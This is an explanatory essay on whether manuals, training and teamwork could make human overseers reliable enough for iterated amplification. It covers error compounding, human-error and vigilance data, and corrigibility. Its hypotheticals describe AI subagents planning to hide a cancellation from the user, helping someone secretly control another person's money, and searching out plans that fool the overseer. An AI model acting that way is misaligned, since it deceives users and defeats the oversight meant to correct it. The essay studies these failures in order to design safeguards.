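# Can manuals, training and teamwork make human overseers reliable enough for iterated amplification?

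## Why does iterated amplification depend on the people it starts from?

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do work that no person could do, or even check, unaided. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed it in the 2010s, partly while working at OpenAI. The method begins with one trusted person, the overseer. Developers train a model on the overseer's answers to questions, then give the overseer several copies of that model as assistants. With their help, the overseer can answer harder questions. The developers then train a new model on those answers and repeat the cycle.

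The model learns what a good answer looks like only from its overseer, so the overseer's mistakes can pass into it, and every overseer makes some. Developers could try to reduce these mistakes with a written manual, selection and training, several overseers on each question, or the working habits of organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews. Whether these measures could be enough depends on what iterated amplification needs from its overseer.

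### How a round of training works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, begin with the problem that some tasks lack good training feedback. Developers can train a model to play Go by using the rules to determine who won, and to label photographs by paying people to label some. Neither approach works for choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, because human judgements of the designs may be far from the best possible and the real results take ten years to arrive.

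Iterated amplification breaks the question into smaller ones. The overseer, H, receives the question "Which design is better?" and writes a subquestion, perhaps "Which costs more to build?" The current model, X, answers it. H reads the answer, asks another subquestion, and after a fixed number of these exchanges writes a final answer. H and the copies of X together form the amplified system, Amplify(H, X). In the next step, distillation, the developers train X to predict the amplified system's final answers without the intermediate steps.

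At the start X answers at random, so it is no help to H, who answers only the simple questions H can handle alone. X learns to imitate those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for X, and X learns to answer the harder questions too. The amplified system always stays slightly more capable than the model, which is trained to match it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the procedure as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), where Amp(M) is a human answering questions with access to M.

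Developers can also distill the amplified system without imitation, by having it score the model's behaviour and training the model to earn high scores. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an outsider's guide, includes Christiano's comments on a draft, in which he says he prefers this version. He adds that the scores would have to come from the overseer and the AI assistants as a team, because a person alone would not understand what a very capable model was doing.

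A person cannot take part in every exchange, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate how the overseer chooses the next subquestion and combines the answers. In their experiments, this model needed between 6,000 and 24,000 consultations of the overseer, H, per task, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. This makes the method practical, but it also means that relatively few decisions shape all the later training, so a consistent bad habit in those decisions will carry over into the training data.

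Iterated amplification has no external score that would correct such a habit. The paper compares its method with expert iteration, the technique behind the game-playing program AlphaZero, in which a slow search finds better moves than a neural network would choose by itself and the network then learns to predict them. In Go, the score is independent of this process, so a policy that plays badly loses. In iterated amplification, the objective exists only in the way the overseer splits questions and combines answers, which "usually involves both facts and value judgments". If an overseer consistently undervalues night-shift workers when comparing transit designs, the model will learn to do the same, and training will not penalize it.

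The 2018 experiments could not test how much this matters, because no person took part. A hand-written program replaced the human overseer, and the tasks were five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network. In its post on the work, OpenAI explained that using an actual human "introduces complications" and that it had left this for later.

### HCH, the idealized limit

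If the cycle ran indefinitely and every model copied its target perfectly, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, an essay first posted in 2016, Christiano (2018) imagines a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano called this the best way he then had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment".

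HCH is only as good as Hugh's way of working. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the tree of copies grows forever and nobody in it does any work. If he answers what he can and splits what he can't, the copies get smaller questions and pass their answers back up the tree. One reader of the essay suggested that an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer would also satisfy the definition of HCH. Christiano agreed that the definition can have several solutions when the chain of questions never ends. He said he would not count on the method to avoid a bad solution by itself, so somebody has to rule it out.

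In the same discussion, Christiano was asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each copy had one day to think and could put ten questions to the level below. He guessed that it might get from no calculus to general relativity, but said that this depended on the human and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, all by copies of the same person. His hopes for HCH depend on this person being "suitably prudent and wise". Even with such a person, he saw a tradeoff, because a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests.

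### The safety argument and its base case

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critic's essay, writes the cycle as a recursion: A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where A[n] is the assistant after n rounds. The argument for safety follows the same recursion. It has the form of a mathematical induction, in which one proves a claim for the starting case and then proves that each case hands it on to the next:

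1. **Base case:** the unaided overseer H is trustworthy.
2. **Amplification step:** if H and A[n] are trustworthy, then so is Amplify(H, A[n]).
3. **Distillation step:** if Amplify(H, A[n]) is trustworthy, then so is the assistant A[n+1] that learns from it.

If all three hold, every assistant in the series is trustworthy, however capable it becomes. (The untrained A[0] is not a problem, because H can ignore it.) H is also part of the amplification step, so the same person, or a model of that person, directs the assistants in every round.

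Critics have doubted both steps, and also whether the method would ever produce a powerful system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a summary published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), could not find "any concrete setup and consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" in which the scheme works. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) dismisses the algorithms as a dead end, but tries to rescue the idea of an AI that acts only as its supervisor would approve. It also argues that no human overseer could inspect the billions of plans such a system would consider, so a learned substitute must do it, and its judgments may differ from the person's. These doubts may well be right, but they are separate from the base case, because even flawless amplification and distillation would only scale up the judgment of whoever they started from.

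If the base case holds only 99% of the time, the conclusion can hold far less often. Suppose H gives an untrustworthy answer to one question in a hundred, at random, and the first assistant reproduces this rate. An overseer who consults ten such assistants has about a 10% chance of receiving at least one bad answer. If one bad answer spoils the result, and the next assistant learns this failure rate, the following round fails about 63% of the time, and the one after that almost always. In the ten-level tree, a Hugh who turned against his colleagues on one day in a million would do so more than a thousand times.

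These assumptions are harsh, because real overseers would notice some bad answers and many subquestions matter little. But Christiano and colleagues observed an effect in the same direction. In one of their puzzles, the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model was at the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. This happened even though the overseer was a program, which could not get tired or bored.

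### Trying to help and being right

So far "trustworthy" has covered two different qualities, corrigibility and correct judgement. Overseers are corrigible if they cooperate with the people they work for, which means being honest, helpful and willing to accept correction. Their judgement is correct if their answers are right. An overseer can have either quality without the other, just as an honest bookkeeper can make arithmetic mistakes and an embezzler can make none.

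Christiano's argument relies mainly on corrigibility because of what he wants the method to deliver. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* illustrates this aim with an AI painting a wall for someone who wants it blue. If the AI's goal is to paint the wall whatever colour the user wants, it is aligned in the sense Christiano cares about, even if it guesses the colour wrongly or paints badly. In his comments he says that the method is not "really intended to avoid catastrophic mistakes", only intentional catastrophic actions. People have to guard against mistakes separately, by making a well-intentioned system more competent or keeping it away from jobs where its failures would be disastrous, as they would with a well-intentioned human assistant. He aims for a system about as capable as the same data, computing power and techniques would otherwise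 have produced.

The other reason is that corrigibility looks much easier to pass on to successors. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) considers an agent that has learned a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences. If the agent just pursues those preferences, it will build successors that share the distortion, and further errors will accumulate. A corrigible agent with the same distortion at least knows that the overseer would want the error fixed, so it helps to fix it, and small errors tend to shrink. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction". It also takes little knowledge of people to predict that they will object to being deceived, or that someone who presses an off button wants the machine to stop.

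The induction is plausible only if small drifts correct themselves, because nobody could show that a vague quality like good values survives a hundred rounds of copying without drift. With self-correction, one can treat failure as a distinct event that may happen in any round, and ask how often it does. Christiano writes that his earlier arguments about preserving "benign" behaviour should have been about corrigibility. The base case is then more modest, because the starting person needs to deal honestly with others and let them find his or her mistakes. A good many people fit that description, since it does not require being right about everything.

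Christiano himself calls the argument "not at all formal", and he grants that corrigibility learned from examples does not adequately protect against failures in that same learning. Yudkowsky worries that a system might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people but behave quite differently once it is more intelligent. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being an explicit principle that a more intelligent system could reinterpret. Nobody had built such systems at the time of this disagreement, and neither side could point to a test.

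An overseer who wants to help can still produce a system that is not corrigible, meaning that it no longer accepts correction. Suppose the overseer splits a user's request into "What does this user value?" and "Which action best serves those values?" Both subquestions look harmless, but together they make the system serve an approximate model of the user, with no point at which the user can object. So the people amplification starts from need some correct judgement, particularly about which ways of dividing a task are dangerous. Common sense may not supply that judgement, though written instructions conceivably could.

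### Random errors, systematic errors and attacks

Overseers can fail in ways that call for quite different remedies, and the bookkeeper can illustrate them.

A random error is a mistake that a second overseer, given the same question, would probably not repeat. For example, a bookkeeper copying an invoice might type 54 for 45, but a colleague who enters the same invoice will almost certainly type 45.

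A systematic error is a mistake that most overseers make on the same question because they share a bias, a gap in knowledge or a faulty instruction. If a firm's handbook still gives last year's tax rate, every bookkeeper who follows it will reach the same wrong total, and comparing their totals won't reveal the error. It is often impossible to tell from a single wrong figure whether the error is systematic. Finding out requires giving the same work to someone else, preferably someone who has not read the handbook.

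An attack is an input that makes an otherwise cooperative overseer stop cooperating, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a bookkeeper who has been honest for twenty years might read a message saying that the owners are about to empty the pension fund, and start hiding money from them. The writer of the message may have sincerely believed it. Random and systematic errors can affect an overseer's judgement or cooperation, but an attack always affects cooperation, which the induction most needs to preserve. Voting among several overseers can remove much of the random error, but it does little about systematic errors or attacks that would also work on the other overseers. Christiano's main proposal against attacks is to restrict what each overseer sees.

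## How reliable must an overseer be, and how reliable are people?

Random errors are the easiest of these failures to quantify. In Christiano's example, ten answers that are each bad 1% of the time give a 10% chance of failure. By "bad" he means worse than a slip, since he models an unreliable overseer as one who is trustworthy 99 times in 100 and actively hostile the other time. It is therefore reasonable to assume that one bad decision can ruin the rest.

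### How errors add up in a tree

Suppose an overseer splits a question into ten subquestions, and copies of the overseer do the same at two more levels before anyone answers directly. The tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes. If each node goes wrong independently 1% of the time and any error makes the final answer wrong, the chance of a correct final answer is 0.99^1,111, or about 1 in 70,000. For the whole tree to fail only 10% of the time, each node could go wrong only about once in 10,500 times.

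The assumption that any error is fatal does most of the work here. If a subanswer puts the cost of a tram line 2% too high, the cheaper transit design will probably still look cheaper. If it puts the cost at forty dollars, the overseer will ask again. So let s be the share of bad subanswers that do damage, meaning that the overseer doesn't catch them and they change the result. Let e be the chance that the overseer makes a fatal error at a node, and f(k) the chance that an answer k levels above the bottom is bad. Then f(0) = e, and

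f(k+1) = 1 − (1 − e) × (1 − s × f(k))^10.

While the numbers are small, this is close to e + 10 × s × f(k). With e at 1%, the same tree of 1,111 nodes gives these results:

| Share of bad subanswers that do damage (s) | Chance that the final answer is bad |
|---|---|
| 100% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 2% |

Because each question has ten subquestions, the failure rate levels off however deep the tree grows if fewer than one in ten bad subanswers do damage. At 5%, it never gets much above 2%. If more than one in ten do damage, errors multiply from level to level, and at 20% a deep enough tree would fail about 84% of the time. Splitting each question into three would raise the threshold to one in three, but the overseer would need more levels to do the same work.

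So it is at least as important for the overseer to notice bad answers as to avoid giving them. Christiano's hostile answers are harder to notice than slips, because someone who wants to mislead the overseer will try to make the answer look right. The calculation also treats errors as independent, which they are not if all the copies share a mistaken belief.

### Copying an overseer and learning from an overseer's scores

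The damage also depends on how the developers train the model. If they train it to imitate the overseer, and one demonstration in a hundred is disastrous, a model that imitates the overseer perfectly will produce a disaster one time in a hundred.

Christiano argues that training on the overseer's scores, a form of reinforcement learning, tolerates more overseer failures. Suppose the overseer scores actions from 0 to 1, and normally gives a careful plan 0.8 and a disastrous plan 0. Once in a hundred times, it fails in the worst possible way and gives the careful plan 0 and the disastrous plan 1. The average scores are then 0.792 and 0.01, so a model trained to maximize the average score still chooses the careful plan. In general, a 1% failure rate shifts an action's average score by at most 0.01, so it can reverse the order of two actions only if their normal scores are within about 0.01 of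 each other. Even with a 30% failure rate, the careful plan would still score higher, by 0.56 to 0.30.

But averaging protects against failures only if they are scattered. Suppose one particular kind of disastrous plan fools the overseer every time. Such plans might make up 1% of everything the overseer has scored, so the error rate would be the same as before, yet their average score would be 1. A model that searches for high scores is likely to find these plans, whereas a model trained by imitation would at least not search for them.

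Christiano adds that real training is imprecise, so even a model trained on perfect scores may keep some small chance of making a terrible decision. Amplification would multiply that chance just as it multiplies the overseer's errors. He therefore expects that reinforcement learning may still need procedures that combine several agents to reduce failures.

### A threshold for judges

Some mistakes may shrink or grow depending on how good the overseer is. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) makes this argument about debate, a modified version of iterated amplification in which two AI systems, which learn only to win, argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. In one example, the systems argue about a holiday. One objects to Bali because the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks.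 The judge might not have thought of either point but can follow both.

With a judge like that, debate should give better answers than the judge would give alone. A judge who drops a bias once a debater exposes it will reach fairer verdicts, but one who likes hearing the bias confirmed will reward whichever debater confirms it, and training will make debaters better at doing so. Irving and Askell therefore suggest that debate improves on judges above some threshold of ability and worsens the weaknesses of judges below it. The tree of subquestions also has a threshold, but unlike the one for debate, it can be calculated once we assume how often bad subanswers get through.

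Irving and Askell call their threshold only an intuition. They say there might be a wide middle region instead of a sharp line, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them. If the threshold does exist, they do not know which side of it people are on.

One of their informal trials gives some support to the second doubt. An honest debater and a lying one argued about a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who decided that the liar was the honest one. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who could not tell what the judge was thinking, never corrected the mistake. For the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that whether someone is a good enough judge depends partly on the procedure.

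### Error rates from nuclear plants

We need an error rate for the tree. Engineers have tried to estimate such rates since the 1960s, first for the assembly of nuclear weapons and later for power plants. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) is meant to help analysts estimate how human error affects a plant's safety systems. In its method, the technique for human error rate prediction (THERP), an analyst divides a job into steps, looks up a human error probability for each step, adjusts it for the working conditions and combines the results. *Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)* defines a human error probability as the probability that an error will occur when someone performs a given task, and describes the THERP tables as one of the most common sources of these probabilities.

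A later method, SPAR-H, is simpler. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) explains that analysts start with a standard error rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosis (working out what is going on) and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. They then multiply these rates to allow for conditions such as stress. For a highly complex diagnosis, they multiply the rate by five.

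Christiano's 1% is therefore roughly the error rate a safety engineer would assume for a competent operator diagnosing a problem under ordinary conditions. Even at the lower rate for actions, the tree of 1,111 nodes would fail 67% of the time if any single error made the whole tree fail.

These two rates also affect how finely an overseer should divide the work. Suppose one judgement with a 1% error rate is replaced by ten mechanical steps, each with a 0.1% error rate. The chance that at least one step goes wrong is still about 1%, so dividing the work gains nothing unless someone catches errors along the way. Recovery from error also matters in nuclear plants. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has compiled data on human error, with separate tables for recovery and for how the success of one task depends on another.

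None of these figures can be applied to an overseer with much confidence. Many of them rest on expert estimates, and they describe trained operators doing jobs where everyone can agree afterwards on what the operator should have done. They also count only mistakes, not deliberate betrayal. There are no comparable figures for how often a cooperative person briefly turns hostile, which is the failure Christiano's argument most needs to exclude. Such failures may well be far rarer than 1%.

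### Long watches

People also get worse at some jobs as they go on, which a fixed error rate leaves out. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more submarines as their patrols wore on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, their accuracy in detecting these jumps fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same decline. It is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

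Trying harder does not seem to prevent the decline in vigilance. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of this research, notes that urging Mackworth's volunteers to be especially attentive had no effect, but a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. People may lose sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from everything else. They may shift their criterion, the amount of evidence they want before they report a signal. Or they may simply stop looking for a while. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found in the 1960s that people became more reluctant to report signals but no worse at distinguishing them from everything else. At about the same time, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity. The cause matters because overseers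 who have become too reluctant to object might need only a reminder of how often objections are justified, while those who can no longer see the problem need a rest.

Watching a pointer is duller than answering questions, and the evidence on more demanding tasks is mixed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Harry Jerison in which people monitored three displays at once and their performance fell from the first signal. But J. A. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, though the volunteers missed a fair number of signals throughout. Overseers can also usually set their own pace and reread an answer, while Mackworth's volunteers could not look again once the pointer had moved. Short shifts would still be a simple precaution.

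### Rare mistakes

People also miss things that stay in view, if those things are rare enough. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in crowded images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, which roughly imitated airport baggage screening. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the images did, they missed 30%.

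Experts do much the same at their own jobs. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms into the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that cancers made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Each case went to one radiologist, and together they missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, so those seven were visible to a radiologist who expected them.

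Evans and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison, since the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. One would expect this to make them less careful, but they missed fewer cancers there.

Rarity seems to reduce people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to see it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "nothing there" when targets were rare, but no reliable change in sensitivity. The size of the shift is less certain, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. The data did not show that professional searchers were less prone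 to this shift than novices.

The effect may be much stronger for very rare targets. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied data from a mobile phone game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

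An overseer who reads the work of good assistants is in a similar position, since nearly every answer is fine. Suppose that every bad subanswer the overseer misses does damage. With the miss rates from Wolfe and colleagues, the tree's final answer is bad 2.5% of the time if overseers miss 7% of bad subanswers, and about 32% of the time if they miss 30%. The first figure is on the safe side of the one-in-ten line and the second is well past it. The true figure would probably lie in between, because bad answers would become more common higher up the tree and overseers there would start to expect them. Better assistants are still worth having, because missing 30% of a few bad answers lets fewer through than missing 7% of a great many. But developers cannot assume that overseers will catch mistakes as reliably in ordinary work as they do in a test full of mistakes.

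The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and other colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Detection improved only when they inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they were right. This also increased false alarms. For an overseer, the equivalent would be an occasional batch of answers with many planted mistakes, after which the overseer would waste some time on sound answers.

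### How far this applies to open-ended judgement

Opening a bag can settle whether it holds a tool, and a biopsy can settle whether a mammogram shows cancer. There may be no such check on an overseer's judgement that one transit design treats night-shift workers more fairly than another. Researchers have to decide what counts as an error on such questions before they can state an error rate. Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, then moving towards questions about values. That would give error rates only for the questions that have answers, and overseers might do better or worse on the others.

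A lack of feedback could even reverse the rare-target effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "nothing there" in experiments where people got feedback after each trial, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare the targets were. They also discuss experiments by David Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items that varied by degrees, without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened their idea of what belonged in it. Harmfulness and unfairness are also matters of degree, and iterated amplification is meant for tasks where good feedback is scarce. So an overseer whose assistants keep improving might miss the few harmful answers that remain, as the radiologists missed cancers, or might start objecting to harmless ones.

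## Could the overseer's job be written down in a manual?

An overseer who decides alone what deserves an objection may come to object too rarely or too often. A safety team could make many of these decisions in advance and write them down. How much this would help depends on what the overseer is supposed to contribute. The definition of HCH leaves this open because it does not specify how the person chooses the subquestions.

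### Three pictures of the person in HCH

William Saunders, an AI safety researcher who has written about Christiano's proposal, describes three ways to fill this gap.

In the simplest version of the overseer's job, a worker named Bob takes it through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Bob sees one question, thinks briefly, asks other workers some subquestions and writes an answer. He has no special instructions. Safety is supposed to come from Bob himself, because he means well and thinks in ordinary human concepts, so his reasoning should stay close to what people would endorse. The workers also write to each other in plain language, so someone can read their messages. To support this picture, we would want records of people like Bob dealing honestly with many kinds of question, and we would want to inspect whole trees of messages to see whether the workers'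 honesty carries over to the group.

Saunders's lookup table does not need Bob. A safety team led by Alice writes down 100 million questions that it claims capture all human reasoning. For each one, the team also writes the subquestions to ask and simple code to combine the answers. This table is then the "human" in HCH, and safety comes from the team's knowledge and care. The team could support its case for safety with proofs about the table's properties and demonstrations that the table works, and anyone could inspect an entry before the system used it. The team would also have to show that 100 million questions are enough. If each entry took 15 minutes, the table would take about 12,500 working years to write.

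The overseer's manual combines the two. Alice's team writes instructions for splitting up questions corrigibly, and Bob studies and applies them while the team monitors his work. The team has already run many experiments with people like Bob, so they know roughly what he will do. Saunders regards Bob as a compressed lookup table, necessary only because the full table is too long to write. He compares Bob to a trained translator, who can put any ten-word English sentence into German on request, even though nobody could list all the translations. As with the table, safety comes from the team's preparation, but here the team also needs evidence that overseers who have read the manual do what the team expects.

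In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano guesses that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will rely on an explicit core of reasoning that researchers understand. This core could be a giant table of human answers to simple questions, which the system would consult repeatedly. He gives the other 50% to a "messy core learned from humans", which is closer to Bob without a manual.

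### Why good sense may not be enough

Saunders thinks the picture of Bob as an uninstructed worker is incomplete. He grants that a system of well-meaning people might be safer than one with no people. But he finds it hard to trust that such a system could keep growing without someone handing control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident.

This could happen without anyone making a visible mistake. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, an organization that studied how to divide up cognitive work, describes workers who each do their best with the small piece they see. Since nobody sees the whole, the failure can go unnoticed. Ought suggests letting workers call up and inspect the entire tree of questions. But they would have to inspect a large tree in small pieces too, which may require the ability the system lacks.

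An example is the earlier split of a user's request into "What does the user want?" and "What action is best according to those values?", which Saunders and Christiano both use. Suppose Amina asks for help reducing her household's spending. One worker answers the first question with a sensible list of what she wants, which is to save money, pay her bills on time and keep the house running, but leaves out that her daughter loves her piano lessons. Another worker, who receives only the list, looks for the action that best satisfies it and decides to cancel the lessons just after Amina has checked her bank statement, because if she notices, she will restore them and spending will rise again. Both workers have answered their questions honestly, but together they have planned to hide something from the user.

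The second worker treated the list as final, although it was only a guess about someone they could have asked. Christiano concludes that overseeing takes more than "being sensible". Overseers would need to understand which kinds of optimization make a system incorrigible, and avoid them. He thinks a sufficiently paranoid person could conceivably do this already, but he expects it to go well only because he expects researchers to make progress on the theory.

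In a discussion of Wei Dai's essay *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders suggested that the split is dangerous when the workers on the second question understand the user better than those on the first did. They can then foresee that the user would object to the plan, which gives them a reason to conceal it. Christiano answered that the second question is never safe to ask, even with a very good model of the user and only a mild search for the best action. He recommended asking instead what one should do, given one's best guess about the user's values. An overseer who asks this has a reason to check the guess with the user.

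The same discussion shows how easily people misread advice of this kind. Dai had assumed that any description of the user's values would include uncertainty about them, so he thought the example was about something else. He pointed out that he and Saunders had both misunderstood it, and guessed that over 80% of readers had too. Christiano agreed that it was confusing, and added that he could not write the correct instruction well because he did not know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. A hired overseer with 15 minutes would probably do worse than these specialists, who could question each other for as long as they liked, so a team would have to test its manual on people who had no part in writing it.

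### How a team could develop a manual

Saunders only outlines this work. The team thinks about how to split tasks, experiments with people like Bob, and monitors the results. In practice, the work could go through four stages.

To draft the manual, the team would collect many examples of questions split into parts, decide which splits are dangerous, and write rules with reasons and worked examples. Some rules could protect the whole tree. Ought notes that a bad answer can do more damage if its author did not make clear how far others could rely on it. A rule could therefore require authors to say what each answer is based on and how sure they are of it.

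To test the manual, the team would hire overseers, give several of them the same question separately, and compare their splits with ones the manual's writers had predicted in writing. If the overseers all do different things, the manual probably has a gap. If they agree with each other but not with the writers, the wording is probably misleading and has created a systematic error. The team would also have to assemble the splits into complete trees, because the problem with Bob's treatment of Amina's request appears only when someone follows both halves.

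The team would need to run many of these trials. If it finds no dangerous split in 3,000 randomly chosen questions, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. The tree of 1,111 nodes needed an error rate of about 1 in 10,500 if any error was fatal, and showing that would take about 31,500 trials without a failure. At 15 minutes each, the trials would take about four years of full-time work for one person, which a team could manage. But the result would hold only for questions like those in the sample, and only if the reviewers could recognize a dangerous split.

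**Monitoring.** Once the overseers start real work, the team would read a sample of their answers and slip in questions with known traps. The traps would also test whether the reviewers are still paying attention, since reviewers who rarely see bad splits may start to miss them, as the radiologists missed cancers. The team would also ask overseers to report any question that no rule seems to fit.

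To revise the manual after a bad answer, the team has to find the rule responsible. One participant in the discussion of Dai's essay proposed building trees in which people could trace a wrong word back to the overseer who produced it. Another replied with the example of a sentence with two possible meanings, where a separate large group of subquestions estimates how likely each meaning is. If the system picks the wrong meaning, it may be very hard to tell which of the many answers caused the mistake.

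Correcting the manual would not correct the assistants already trained on answers given under the old rule. The team would have to replace those answers and retrain every assistant from the first affected round onwards. Ought describes a way to limit part of this work. Every piece of the tree stays open for improvement, and a change to one piece marks the pieces that depend on it as out of date, so overseers would redo only those pieces. The team would still have to test the changed rule from scratch.

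### A sample rule

The following rule is an illustration and does not come from a real manual. It builds on the question that Christiano recommends.

> When a question asks what to do for a user, ask what we should do given that our list of the user's wishes is only a best guess, rather than which action is best according to that list. Reject any step that would make it harder for the user to see what we are doing or to stop it.

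The rule covers Amina's request, and overseers can apply it without a theory of corrigibility. An overseer who follows it passes on the list, marked as a guess, and the next worker proposes cancelling two subscriptions that nobody uses. Piano lessons are a large expense that the list does not mention, so the worker suggests asking Amina about them. If anyone thinks of timing the cancellation of the lessons for just after she has checked her statement, they must reject the idea under the rule's last sentence.

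Now suppose Amina shares the account with her husband, Tomas, and he asks for a way to limit her spending to $50 a week without her finding out. Tomas is the user, so the rule protects his ability to see and stop what the system does, but it does not protect Amina. An overseer could follow the rule exactly and still help Tomas secretly control her money. Many people would object anyway, which gives them a clear advantage over a table. But an overseer further down the tree might receive only the question "Which account settings limit card payments to $50 a week?", an ordinary banking question that even a very decent person would answer.

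The team could revise the rule to protect everyone an action affects. Read literally, the new rule might require the overseer to consult the piano teacher before cancelling the lessons, so the team would have to write an exception. They would learn about such cases from trials or overseers' reports, but each fix could create more of them.

### Would researchers have to foresee every problem?

Dai objected that the table and the manual give up a reason for optimism about Christiano's approach. The researcher Daniel Dewey had compared the approach with MIRI's programme of "highly reliable agent design", which sought a formal understanding of sound reasoning. Dewey thought a system that learns from people how to reason would cope better with unanticipated problems, because researchers would not have to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before building it. But if Bob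 only decompresses a table that Alice's team has worked out, the system gains little from his own way of reasoning, and the team again has to foresee every problem.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai also worries about the many things people know but cannot put into words, such as how to tell what an ambiguous request means. Overseers may be able to use this knowledge only when they see the whole request. If developers show them only small fragments, to protect them from attacks, the manual has to spell out what the overseers would otherwise have understood. Dai asks whether such overseers would be more than "human transistors", and why the researchers should not program a computer instead.

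Saunders replied that the team can spend a long time preparing an overseer to answer a question in minutes. He also thought that plain-language instructions would be much easier to give than a formal algorithm, though harder to verify. For example, one can tell a person to consider each possible meaning of a word in a sentence, whereas a programmer would first need a dictionary. Dai was unconvinced, since dictionaries exist and are not very expensive to make. Christiano offered two other advantages. Amplification could make it practical to use a procedure that works but is otherwise far too slow, and people who see only small inputs can still do much more than hand-written code. He considered the first more important, but Dai pointed out that it does not require a human overseer.

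Saunders conceded much of the objection about foresight. He agreed that researchers using a lookup table need some way to resolve every mistake, which could take a lot of work. But a person with a manual can notice a typo in a question and still answer it correctly, where the table might fail. He granted that overseers have less to notice when they see very little. Researchers can also make a table more robust with little effort, by automatically adding versions of each question with harmless typos, or by adding a thousand check questions that flag possible trouble. He concluded that the task might be easier than MIRI's but would still be tricky, because the team would need processes that could correct any error that might arise in the reasoning.

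People's ability to notice oddities saves only part of Dewey's argument. Bob can repair a typo because he knows what the question should have looked like, but he may not know what a safe split looks like, so a dangerous one will not seem odd to him. Tomas's request is a better example for Saunders, since Bob may see a wrong that the manual's authors forgot. But when Bob goes beyond the manual, he does something the trials did not test. Safety then depends again on his good sense, which Saunders thought insufficient.

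The check questions may help more, because they can address a plan's result instead of the reasoning behind it. If overseers ask of every plan "Would anyone affected be upset to discover this?", they could catch both the cancelled lessons and the secret spending limit. The team would have to foresee kinds of harm, and there are probably far fewer of those than ways of causing them. But a plan that looked innocent to the overseers who made it may also look innocent to the ones who answer the check questions.

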